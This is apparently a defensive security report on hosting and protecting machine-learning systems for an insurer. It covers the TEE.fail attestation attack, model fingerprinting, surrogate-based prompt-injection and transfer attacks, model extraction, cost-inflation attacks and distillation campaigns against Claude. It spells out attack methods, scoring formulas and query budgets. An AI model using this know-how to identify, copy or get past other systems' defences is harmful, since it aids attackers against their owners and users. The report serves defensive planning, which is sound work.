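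How much confidential computing slows a model depends heavily on the software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same machine with protection on and off. Well-configured models lost 1–3% of their speed, while standard settings could reduce speed by 30–40%. A service that needed 20 GPUs without protection would need 21 at a 3% loss and 31 at a 35% loss.

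Most of that difference came from how the main processor sends instructions to the GPU. With protection on, each instruction passes through an encrypted channel and takes about 16 microseconds to send instead of 3.5. One test program sent about 181 instructions for each step of generating text, and each step took 2.4 times as long with protection on. When the program recorded the instructions and sent them as one batch, the step took only 4% longer.

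Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits from low figures, and they did not measure how long attestation or starting a protected machine takes. Training on eight GPUs had a higher overhead, 10–13%, because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the overhead on Nvidia's H200 was high when the GPU handled few or short requests at once, and fell as the workload grew. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that, with protection on, a larger model reached its limit with fewer simultaneous users. The insurer should therefore test System B with realistic traffic before deciding how many machines to rent.

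### What TEE.fail showed

Confidential computing gives much less protection against someone who can open the server. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, announced in October 2025, in which a small device placed between a memory module and its slot records encrypted data travelling to and from the processor.

Current server chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form. An observer can't read the data but can tell when it repeats. The researchers watched a processor sign an attestation, matched the repeating patterns to the steps of the calculation, and worked out the secret signing key.

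With that key, an attacker can sign a false report for any computer. The researchers passed off another machine's Nvidia attestation as their own and ran unprotected GPU programs that appeared to be protected. A customer who relied on attestation alone would have sent them its data. The key came from a machine with all of Intel's updates, and Intel has indicated that an update can't fix the encryption in existing processors. AMD's chips are also affected.

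Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the researchers built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts. Even the least capable attackers on RAND's scale could afford that, but the locked data centre keeps most of them out. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker also has to compromise the core of the server's operating system, although the server's owner can easily do so.

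Intel and AMD do not intend their products to prevent physical attacks. This is reasonable for a customer who trusts a large provider to guard its buildings but wants protection from a stolen administrator password. It is a serious problem for services that accept any computer with a valid attestation, wherever it is. According to Chuang and colleagues, some of these services now check that a machine is in a secure data centre or accept only particular processors. The insurer should ask its provider for similar evidence of location.

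### Models on users' devices

When a model runs on a user's device, a user who might want to steal it has permanent physical access. The app can store the weights in encrypted form, but it must decrypt them to run the model, and a skilled user can then copy them from memory. If even one user publishes the copied file, others can get the weights without attacking the device themselves. The owner should therefore treat any model on a device it doesn't control as open-box from the day of release. The same applies to a system prompt or filter shipped with the model.

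Suppose the insurer put a small version of System A into its claims app to warn people about incomplete claims. A fraudster could try 10,000 wordings overnight, and the insurer would see only the one the fraudster submitted. The fraudster could also use the weights to calculate gradients instead of guessing. If the small model was trained on the same past claims as the one on the insurer's servers, a wording that fooled one would often fool the other. The weights might also reveal details of those claims.

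The owner also can't recall a model from users' phones, because some people never install updates and an attacker can keep the old version on purpose. The insurer's servers should never trust a score calculated on a phone, because the user could have changed it.

On-device hosting nonetheless has an advantage for privacy. A model on a customer's phone could summarise a medical letter without sending it to anyone, and there would be no central log for a thief to steal. This works well with an unmodified open-weight model, because its weights are already public. Employees' laptops are an intermediate case, because the employer can restrict what people install and lock a lost machine remotely. These controls slow down a thief but don't stop a determined employee from extracting the weights.

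### Jurisdiction, retention and leaving a supplier

Data stored in one country may also be subject to another country's law. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require American providers to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. An insurer that rents servers in Frankfurt from an American company could therefore face demands from both German and American authorities. The provider may sometimes be barred from telling its customer about a demand.

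If the insurer runs its own servers, it would normally receive the order itself and could ask its lawyers to contest it. In a cloud, it can limit what the provider can disclose by encrypting stored data and keeping the keys elsewhere. This protects backups better than live conversations, which must be decrypted for the model to read them. Confidential computing helps protect live conversations, but the provider still has the physical access that the TEE.fail attack requires.

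Court orders can also override a supplier's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted until September. The order did not affect business customers whose agreements prevented OpenAI from storing their conversations. An agreement not to store data is therefore safer than one to delete it after 30 days. The insurer should check whether the agreement covers records kept to detect abuse and binds the supplier's contractors.

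Leaving a supplier is easiest to plan before signing the contract. Suppliers that let customers fine-tune a model often don't let them download the resulting weights. If the insurer had fine-tuned a supplier's model for System B, it would have to fine-tune the replacement from scratch, and would need to have kept its 40,000 conversations to do so. With an open-weight model, it can copy the weights to another cloud. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers rights to switch providers and take their data with them. But a prompt written for one model may work less well with another, so the insurer would have to repeat its tests if it changed models.

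Both companies hold the data during a move, which increases the risk. Afterwards, the insurer should cancel the old access keys, ask for written confirmation of deletion and find out when the last backup expires. A supplier may also withdraw a model or go out of business at short notice. A tested replacement, even a less capable one, would let the insurer leave without rushing the security checks.

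### Choosing an arrangement

An analyst can start with the grades already assigned to the weights and the data in use, together with the attacker level on RAND's scale.

1. Decide whether the owner would be willing to publish the weights. If so, users' devices are an option, and probably the best one when the model handles only the user's own private data. If not, rule them out.
2. For the other arrangements, take the highest disclosure grade among the weights and the data, and find the minimum in the table below.
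3. Remove any provider that a government could compel to disclose data the owner can't afford to have disclosed.
4. Remove any arrangement that the organisation doesn't have the staff to run. A useful test is whether somebody could install an urgent patch within a day or two, including during holidays.
5. Among those that remain, prefer the one that the organisation could leave most easily.

| Highest grade | Attackers up to OC2 | OC3 | OC4 or OC5 |
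|---|---|---|---|
| Public or internal | Any supplier, cloud or own servers | The same, with checks for tampering | Cloud with confidential computing, or own servers |
| Confidential | Supplier that stores nothing, cloud, or own servers | Cloud with separate virtual machines, or own servers | Own servers with no internet connection |
| Restricted | Cloud with separate virtual machines, or own servers | Cloud with confidential computing, or own servers that outsiders can't reach | Isolated own servers, or no system at all |

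The table is a starting point, and an owner should move to a stricter cell if altering the data would do more harm than disclosing it. If no arrangement passes all five steps, the owner can remove the most sensitive data from the system and repeat the steps with a lower grade.

System A has restricted weights and may attract an OC3 group, so the insurer can host it on its own servers as long as outsiders cannot reach them. Since the most likely thief is an employee, the insurer should also require two people to approve any copying of the weights. If the insurer lost the engineers who maintain those servers, a cloud with confidential computing would be the better choice.

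System B handles restricted customer records and faces the same level of attacker, but the public must be able to reach it. A cloud with confidential computing meets the minimum, provided that the inference server is on a private network and the insurer patches it promptly. If the insurer can't patch it promptly, it could use a supplier's model for general questions about policies, which involve no customer records, and send all other questions to its staff.

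## Judging what outsiders can learn before they attack

Once System B is open to the public, anyone can study it with little effort, often without breaking any rule. An attacker would usually read what the insurer has published, find the server, work out which model it runs on, and then learn what the system accepts and refuses. The analyst can take the same steps, recording what each one reveals and whether the insurer would notice.

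### Reading what the owner has published

The owner of a system often discloses much of what an attacker wants to know. The insurer's press release might name the open-weight model behind System B, which an attacker could then download. A job advertisement might ask for experience with a particular inference server, and an attacker could try to exploit flaws in that software. A data scientist's conference paper might list which details of a claim System A reads, and a fraud ring could use the list to decide which parts of a claim to reword.

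The insurer can see almost none of this activity. People read job advertisements and papers on other organisations' websites, and a fraudster who opens the press release looks like any other visitor. But the insurer could repeat the search by having an analyst spend a day collecting everything public about the two systems, including former employees' online CVs and archived copies of deleted pages.

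An organisation can't keep every fact about its system secret. Meta's licence for its Llama 3 models, for example, requires products built on them to display "Built with Llama". The NCSC also points out that much of machine learning comes from academic research, where people share their work, so details of many models in use may already be public.

### Finding the server

Programs that run language models are easy to find because each one answers on a standard network port, such as 11434 for Ollama, unless the owner changes it. Search engines such as Shodan scan the internet and list the servers that respond. Someone using such a list can get a server's address, and often its software version, without contacting the server, so the owner's logs would show only the search engine's scan.

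The best evidence on what happens next comes from honeypots, which are decoy servers with no legitimate users. GreyNoise, a company that sells data about internet attacks, recorded 91,403 sessions on decoys imitating Ollama between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of those sessions (88%) in eleven days. They sent harmless prompts, such as "hi" and "How many states are there in the United States?", to more than 73 model endpoints, the points at which a server might offer a particular model. They were apparently looking for misconfigured servers that would pass a stranger's requests to a commercial model at the owner's expense.

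GreyNoise attributes these sessions to a professional attacker building a list of targets, partly because both addresses had been used before to exploit other software. That is plausible, but the company has a commercial reason to present the danger as serious. It also found a second campaign, in which someone tried to make servers contact outside addresses, and it thinks this was probably the work of security researchers or people seeking rewards for reporting flaws. Its total of "attack sessions" therefore includes some that it doesn't think were criminal.

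Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) found a similar pattern over a different period in their academic study, *OllamaDrama*. They ran four decoys for 84 days, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. They recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses, and 79% of the interactions were only requests for information about the service or its models. Most of the prompts were trivial, such as multiplying 7 by 8 or reversing a random string of letters, and were probably meant to check that a real model was answering.

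A minority of visitors went further and tried to read password files, install software that mines cryptocurrency, or create a model with instructions to ask its users for Bitcoin. But Elzer and colleagues caution that legitimate scanners also visit such servers, so not all of the traffic was hostile. A few addresses also inflate the total number of requests. One sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, 22% of all requests recorded, while a typical address sent two or three. The number of addresses is therefore a better measure of interest than the number of requests, although one attacker can use many addresses.

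Zenity Labs, the research group of another security company, ran decoys imitating four AI programs between February and June 2026. The decoys received about 60,000 requests that checked whether a server was working, about 31,000 for its list of models, and only 446 that asked the model to identify itself. Outsiders have little need to ask this on an unprotected server, because the list already gives the models' names.

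All three studies used decoys that looked unprotected, so they are good evidence that strangers will find and catalogue an open server, but they can't show how often anyone studies a well-protected assistant like System B.

An alarm would be useful on System B's inference server. Only the insurer's own application should contact that server, so a single request for its list of models from anywhere else deserves investigation. Zenity Labs recommends an alarm for short greetings, but this would be much less useful on the public chat, because many customers begin with "hi".

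### Working out which model is answering

When the server doesn't reveal the model's name, an attacker could ask the assistant for it, but the answer is often wrong. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found that a version of Google's Gemma gave its name as GPT-3 and several other models gave theirs as ChatGPT.

Fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions, is more reliable. A good question gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model whatever its system prompt. For *LLMmap*, the first tool of its kind, Pasquini and colleagues trained a classifier on the answers to eight such questions. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) later reduced the number of questions to three, with 93.89% accuracy.

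Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, uses a method simple enough to work through by hand. The questions ask for one-word answers, such as the name of a smell. The attacker first puts each question to every candidate model several times and counts the answers. The attacker then questions the unknown model and gives each candidate *m* the score

score(*m*) = Σ log[(*n* + 0.1) / (*N* + 0.1 × *V*)]

summed over the unknown model's answers. For each answer, *n* is how often candidate *m* gave it, *N* is how often the attacker asked *m* that question, and *V* is one more than the number of different answers from all the candidates. The 0.1 stops a single unexpected answer from ruling out a candidate.

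Suppose the attacker asked each candidate eight times to name a smell and *V* is 20. Model X output "petrichor" six times, and model Y never did. If the unknown model outputs "petrichor", the fraction is 6.1/10 for X and 0.1/10 for Y, so the answer is 61 times as likely to have come from X as from Y. A few unusual answers like this can outweigh many common ones.

Two other recent methods need fewer messages. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, ask for 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355 in a single reply. Models produce some numbers, and some sequences of numbers, more often than others, and a classifier learns these patterns. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, ask the service and the candidate models the same questions about the service's subject and compare the answers. They also give each candidate the first half of the service's reply and check which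 continuation is most similar to the second half.

| Method | Messages to the target | Candidate models | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | 8 | 42 | Over 95% |
| Parikh | 40 | 94 | 92.5% |
| Meng and colleagues | 1 | 51 | 92.7% |
| Li and colleagues | 6 | 27 | 80.6% |

The lowest figure is probably the most relevant to System B, because Li and colleagues tested their method with 18 system prompts, most of which resembled those of real services. In the same test, *LLMmap* was right only 36.6% of the time when its reference answers came from a single general prompt. Even a short system prompt reduced the accuracy of Parikh's method by 6 to 16 percentage points. All the figures in the table apply only if the true model is among the candidates.

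Hiding System B's model would still be difficult. With three guesses instead of one, Li and colleagues' method was right 90.3% of the time, at an average cost of about $0.044 per target. It also traced fine-tuned models to the model they started from in 8 of 12 tests, although these tests covered only two fine-tuned models.

The insurer might notice some methods but not others. A request for 294 numbers would stand out in an insurance assistant's log. A filter for off-topic questions caught 133 of *LLMmap*'s 144 test questions, but only 3 of the 54 that Li and colleagues generated, which resembled questions from ordinary customers. *Invisible Traces* (2025) combines test questions with a classifier that analyzes a service's ordinary replies. Someone who used only the classifier would leave no unusual questions to detect.

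The insurer could disguise the model by rewriting its replies. The filter in *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* made identification by *LLMmap* much less successful while keeping similarity of meaning above 0.94, where 1 is identical. But "the policy covers floods" can score as very similar to "the policy doesn't cover floods", so for System B, rewriting the replies could be more dangerous than letting an attacker identify the model.

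Customers can also use fingerprinting to check what they are buying. For $7.20, Parikh tested 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, which resells access to many models. Of these, 92 matched the advertised model. One endpoint advertised as Llama 4 Maverick was serving Gemma 4. If the insurer moved System B to a supplier's model, it could run the same test regularly to detect unannounced changes.

### Learning what the system accepts

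An attacker who knows the model still needs to learn how the system around it behaves. For System B, that includes how long a message can be, which topics the system refuses, and which other programs it can call. Zenity Labs saw visitors test for such details with calculations, requests to list files and attempts to obtain the system prompt. This step is the easiest for the insurer to see, because the attempts produce refusals and errors. Counting these for each account would help the insurer tell a confused customer from someone testing the system's limits.

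Small technical details can reveal more than the owner intends. Companies that sell access to a model usually bill by the token and report how many tokens each message used. Parikh found that a one-line question used 1,247 input tokens on Grok 4.7 but only 12 on GPT-4o. The difference was the same for every message, which indicates a long hidden text ahead of the user's words. An attacker can't read the text from the count, but can learn that there is something to extract, and could see from a change in the count that the owner had edited it. System B's customers don't need token counts, so the insurer shouldn't send them.

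A fraudster can see from System A's claim form which details the insurer collects, but not which ones the classifier uses. The NCSC warns that knowing how a system prepares its inputs brings an attacker closer to open-box access. A message such as "claims without a police report take longer" helps honest claimants, but a fraudster could also infer from it what to include in a false claim. That claim would look ordinary to the insurer, and might come with a convincing police report.

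### Building a stand-in

An attacker uses this information mainly to build a surrogate model, which they control and use as a stand-in for the target. They develop an attack on the surrogate and then try it on the target. An attack that works on both is called a transfer attack. Attacks can transfer because models trained for the same task on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, and a fine-tuned model keeps much of the behaviour of the model it was based on. The attacker can fail thousands of times on the surrogate in private, so the target's owner sees only the final attempts.

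The name of System B's parent model is useful because an attacker could download that model, calculate gradients, and search for wording that makes it follow injected instructions. Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack by fingerprinting a model and then optimising a prompt injection for it. They note that a closed commercial model gives only partial protection, because the attacker can practise on the model developer's own service, where the company that built the application won't see the attempts.

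The clearest measurements come from *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025), which studied Magika, a model that identifies an attachment's file type so that Gmail can send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published Magika, and the researchers found that Gmail used exactly the same weights, so they could work with the real model instead of a surrogate. Changing 13 bytes of a file fooled Magika in 90% of cases without damaging the file. To get a malicious PDF through Gmail, they also had to choose one that popular antivirus scanners had missed and remove its file extension. They had Google's permission and sent the PDF only to their own account.

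They then tested what would happen if Gmail's model differed from the published one. An attacker would now have to train stand-ins. The first row below gives the result for identical models when the file doesn't have to keep working:

| What the owner keeps secret | Success of the attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% with 5 bytes changed |
| The weights of a retrained model | 35% with 10 bytes changed and one stand-in, and much higher with several |
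| Which parts of each file the model reads | Above 90% with enough stand-ins |
| A key that scrambles the file before the model reads it | 20% with 50 bytes changed and 512 stand-ins |

Retraining helped only against an attacker with few stand-in models. The secret key worked much better and added less than a millionth of a second per file, and Google now uses it in Gmail. Nasr and colleagues warn that the key doesn't stop attacks that query the real system directly and might make a model much less accurate on harder tasks. There is no reason to expect the same percentages for a language model.

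An attacker can also build a copy of a model when its owner has published nothing about it. One case in MITRE ATLAS, the public catalogue of attacks, involves an email filter sold by Proofpoint. According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, the filter gave each word a score and marked an email as spam if its total was too low. It also wrote scores into the email's headers, technical lines that most people never read. Researchers collected these scores and used them to train a copy of the filter. They studied the copy to learn what the filter scored highly, then wrote malicious emails that the real filter let through.

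PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces the ATLAS record, classifies the case as an exercise by researchers at Silent Break Security, so it isn't evidence of a criminal attack. But the official list of software flaws includes it as CVE-2019-20634. Vulners' *CVE 2019 20634* says the scores in the email headers made the copy possible. Nobody outside the company needed those scores to read an email. The insurer should likewise check that System A's scores never appear in letters to claimants, file names or the code of a web page.

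### How much to keep secret

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security engineers now apply the idea widely, because an owner can replace a key after a leak but can rarely replace a whole design. Gmail's new defence follows this rule. An attacker may know exactly how it works, and Google can train a new version with another key if the first one leaks.

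Principle 1.3 of the NCSC's guidance, "Minimise an adversary's knowledge", is compatible with this if owners rely on secrecy only to make an attack slower or more expensive, and on something else to limit the damage. Under the principle, owners should weigh the reasons for sharing information against the risk, both for the current system and for any future use of the same model. Secrecy is also more justified in machine learning than in cryptography, because no machine-learning design comes with a proof of security and attackers benefit from practising in private.

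The value of a secret depends on how hard it is to discover. System B's parent is a weak secret because an outsider could probably identify it with a few ordinary questions. An attacker may not need to identify it, since some strategies in the prompt-injection competition run by Dziemian and colleagues worked on several model families. The insurer should assume that attackers know the parent and rely on restricting which records the assistant can fetch. System A's list of claim details is more worth protecting because it is harder to discover and more useful to a fraud ring.

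Secrecy also has drawbacks. Customers can't judge whether to trust an assistant if they don't know what it is for or where it fails, and outside researchers are less likely to find a flaw in a system they can't examine. Google's publication of Magika made it easier for researchers to attack Gmail, but Magika's developers had also invited outsiders to look for inputs like those used in the attack, and the study led to a stronger defence. If Google had kept the model private, criminals would have found an attack harder, but these researchers might never have found the weakness.

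The NCSC therefore recommends giving people a way to report vulnerabilities and allowing researchers to publish them. Someone who finds a flaw in System B but has nowhere to report it may post it online instead.

The owner can often publish less detail and still meet users' needs. Customers need to know that they are talking to an AI system, what it may get wrong and what happens to their data. They don't need to know software versions or a filter's rules. The insurer could give auditors a complete model card under contract and publish a shorter one.

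Publishing a defence can even strengthen it. If the insurer announced that investigators check a random sample of the claims System A doesn't flag, some fraudsters might decide the risk of being caught was too high. The announcement would be of little use to fraudsters, because nobody can know in advance which claims will be sampled.

### Reviewing information before release

The NCSC recommends a process for checking material before it becomes public. For the insurer, it might work as follows:

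1. List the kinds of material that need a review. These should include job advertisements, papers, conference talks, code, privacy policies and marketing, as well as case studies that suppliers write about their customers.
2. Have the author mark every fact about the data, the model, the software, the accepted inputs and the defences.
3. Check whether each fact is already public or easy to discover by using the system. Withholding it may then gain very little.
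4. Combine the remaining facts with what is already public, and compare the result with the attacks in ATLAS and the system's own known weaknesses. Consider planned uses of the model too.
5. Write down who would benefit from each fact, then look for less detailed wording that would serve them equally well.
6. Ask a data scientist, a security specialist and somebody from the business side for comments, and have a named manager make the decision.
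7. If the system would become unsafe once a fact was known, treat that as a flaw to fix, because the fact may leak anyway.

The results might look like this:

| Proposed release | Who benefits | What an attacker gains | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release naming System B's parent | Few customers | A model to practise on, though fingerprinting would probably reveal it | Leave out the name unless the licence requires it |
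| Job advertisement giving the inference server's version | Applicants, slightly | Known flaws to try | Describe the skills and leave out the version |
| Paper listing the claim details that System A reads | Other researchers | Which parts of a claim to reword | Publish the method with invented data |
| Notice that investigators check random claims | Honest customers | Very little | Publish |
| Address for reporting security flaws | Researchers and customers | Almost nothing | Publish |

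Recruiters and marketing staff release much of this material, so they also need to recognise what needs a review and know whom to send it to, though they don't have to understand transfer attacks. The insurer should also promise an answer within a couple of working days, because staff with a deadline will be tempted to skip a review that takes three weeks.

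## Estimating what an attacker gains from repeated queries

An attacker can identify System B's model with a few messages. Someone who goes on to send thousands may want to copy the model, find an input that gets past it, or run up the insurer's bill. The analyst needs to estimate how many queries each attack takes and what they would cost the attacker, because a limit that makes one attack unprofitable may hardly affect another.

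### Copying a simple model

The easiest model to copy is a linear one that returns exact scores. It multiplies each of its *d* inputs by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

*f*(*x*) = *b* + Σ *wᵢxᵢ*

The attacker must find *d* + 1 numbers, the *d* weights and *b*, and each query gives one equation. Suppose a model has three inputs. If the attacker sets them all to 0 and the model returns 0.10, then *b* is 0.10. If the attacker changes only the first input to 1 and the score rises to 0.35, the first weight is 0.25. Repeating this for the other two inputs gives their weights, so the attacker can copy the whole model with four queries. Any *d* + 1 inputs will work as long as none of the equations follows from the others, but zeros and ones make the arithmetic easy.

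Many classifiers return a probability *p* instead of a plain sum. Logistic regression is a common example. The attacker can recover its sum by calculating log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) and then proceed as before. If System A were a logistic regression that read 40 details of a claim and showed claimants its exact scores, an attacker could copy it with 41 claims.

An attacker who sees only labels needs more queries, because a label such as "pay" or "investigate" shows only which side of a boundary the claim is on. The attacker can start with one claim that passes and one that doesn't, try a claim halfway between them, and keep halving the gap. Twenty halvings locate a point on the boundary to within about a millionth of the original distance. With *d* inputs, it takes *d* suitable points to fix the boundary, so for 40 inputs the attacker needs about 800 queries instead of the 41 needed with scores.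 The resulting copy makes the same decisions but doesn't reproduce the scores. The method also needs inputs that can vary smoothly, so it can't halve the gap on a yes-or-no input such as whether there is a police report.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) credits Tramèr and colleagues with the first formal account, in 2016, of attacks that copy a model by querying it. They copied linear models, decision trees and small neural networks with a moderate number of queries. Copying a logistic regression that recognised handwritten digits on Amazon's prediction service took 650 queries and just over a minute.

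Large language models have too many weights to solve for all of them this way, but researchers have recovered some. A language model's last step multiplies a list of internal numbers by a large matrix to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary. The internal list is much shorter than the vocabulary, so once an attacker has collected enough sets of scores, each new set is a combination of earlier ones. This reveals the length of the internal list and, up to an unknown transformation, the matrix. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this to two older OpenAI models for under $20 and estimated that the same attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then restricted the features that made the attack possible. The matrix is only one layer, so it is not enough to run the model.

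### Finding an input that passes

A fraudster who sees exact scores could try to get a false claim paid without copying the model, by changing one detail at a time and keeping the changes that make the claim look more honest. Testing 40 details around one starting claim takes 41 queries and gives an estimate of the gradient at that claim. Ten rounds would take 410 queries.

When a model returns only labels, most small changes to an input have no visible effect. The attacker has to start with an input that passes and gradually change it towards the one they want, checking that it still passes. This usually takes more queries, though knowledge of the subject can greatly reduce the number. The winners of the 2021 phishing contest needed 320 queries and did not need gradients.

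Queries to System A are unusually expensive because each one is an insurance claim. In the earlier fraud example, the fraudster lost an average of $700 on each false claim, but made $1,550 on each claim with a wording that worked. If finding that wording took 30 claims, the search would cost $21,000, and the fraudster would recover it with 14 more claims that used the wording.

A limit on claims per policyholder would make the fraudsters use more identities but would not change these figures much. Slow and uninformative answers might change them more. If the insurer took three weeks over each claim and every attempt depended on the result of the last, 30 attempts would take 90 weeks. Fraudsters could file several claims at once, but they would then learn less from each.

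### Running up the owner's bill

An attacker who only wants to cost the owner money doesn't need to learn anything from the replies. Suppose the insurer moved System B to a supplier that charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. An ordinary exchange (one request and its reply) with 3,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens would cost 0.9 cents. One with 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens would cost 30 cents, about 33 times as much.

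If System B normally handled 10,000 exchanges, the insurer would pay $90 a day. Someone who sent 20,000 of the longest messages would add $6,000 a day, at almost no cost to themselves. Limiting customers' messages to 1,000 tokens and replies to 600 would reduce the added cost to about $280 a day, assuming that the system prompt and retrieved records added another 3,000 tokens. Limiting tokens protects the budget much better than limiting only the number of messages.

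The insurer should also set a maximum daily spend, but this protects only its money. An attacker who used up the budget early would leave other customers without the assistant for the rest of the day. The insurer faces a similar choice with rented machines. It can pay for more computers when demand rises, or keep the number fixed and let customers wait.

Thieves can also steal the key that an organisation uses to pay for a supplier's model and run up charges on its account, which is called LLMjacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who stole such a key during an intrusion and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A spending limit on each key and an alert for unusual use would reduce the loss.

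### Copying a language model by distillation

An attacker can use distillation to copy a language model's behaviour without working out its weights. In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a "teacher" model, saves the replies, discards the poor ones, and trains a "student" model to produce similar replies to similar prompts. The student has its own weights and may have a different architecture. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's answers and use the grades in further training. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

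An attacker may need only a few thousand replies to copy a narrow skill. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026, mentions a 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and ended up with 10,750 examples for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

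More queries don't always produce a better copy of a model. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tested four copying methods with between 100 and 10,000 queries. With one method, copies made with 10,000 queries were markedly less capable than those made with 1,000. With two others, the copies stayed about as capable, but their answers were much less like the target's at 10,000 queries. The choice of questions and the training method also mattered, so an owner can't judge the damage from the query count alone.

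An attacker's gain also depends on the kind of copy the queries produce. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* cites a distinction between accuracy, where the copy matches the original on ordinary inputs, and fidelity, where it matches even on inputs designed to mislead. A competitor would probably need only accuracy, but a fraudster who wanted to practise against System A would need fidelity, because a copy that made different mistakes would be a poor guide to which false claims would pass.

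### The campaigns against Claude

Grosse and colleagues concluded in 2023 that research on model extraction assumed more queries than attackers could realistically send. Events in 2026 have made that conclusion out of date for the most popular language models. On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. The main targets were coding, the use of software tools, and reasoning in multi-step tasks.

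Dividing 16 million exchanges by 24,000 accounts gives an average of about 670 per account. A programmer could easily send that many in a few weeks, so a limit low enough to stop the campaign would also have stopped paying customers. Some accounts sent far more, because Moonshot used only "hundreds" of them. Even if it had 999, they would have averaged about 3,400 exchanges each. A limit of 1,000 would have affected those accounts, but Moonshot could have stayed under it with about 3,400 accounts, far fewer than the 20,000 that one reseller was running at the same time.

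Later disclosures give dates as well as the number of accounts, which makes daily averages possible. The first Alibaba row comes from Anthropic's letter to two US senators, as described in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The other rows come from Anthropic's September report.

| Campaign in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
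|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |

Alibaba's activity would have stood out in individual accounts only on its busiest day. Six exchanges a day per account is fewer than many people have with a chatbot in a single morning. In total, Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July, a period that overlaps with the one in the letter.

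According to Anthropic, Moonshot's six a day came from its own customers, who believed they were using its Kimi model. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed their requests to Claude, returned Claude's replies and kept at least some of those replies for training. It accused DeepSeek of the same. Some of the requests contained working passwords and personal details. Other companies bought saved conversations from resellers that offer access to Claude. An organisation that uses a supplier's model through a cheap reseller should therefore consider that its customers' questions may end up in somebody's training data.

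### How Anthropic traced them

Anthropic linked the accounts by what they had in common. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Many prompts were ordinary on their own, such as a request to act as an expert data analyst and explain the reasoning fully, but variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

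Anthropic identified the companies using IP addresses and request metadata. Some metadata led to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and some matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Other AI companies had seen some of the same groups on their services.

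Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check its attributions. It also competes with the companies it accused and has long supported limits on chip exports to China. Other companies have made similar claims. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

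The NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu), and judged that the Chinese government probably knew. Their advisory has at least one problem with its dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not release them until August and September 2025.

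The accused companies have said little publicly. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times' request for comment when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Moonshot declined to comment in September, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters in October.

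China's Commerce Ministry called the U.S. accusations baseless in a statement on 9 September, and said distillation was a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also said that American developers had distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

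### Whether distillation is theft

Distillation is not illegal, as Reuters notes in the NDTV report. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to develop competing models, so a customer who does this may breach their contract. US officials told Chinese regulators in July that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side said it was open to acting where that was true but made no firm commitment.

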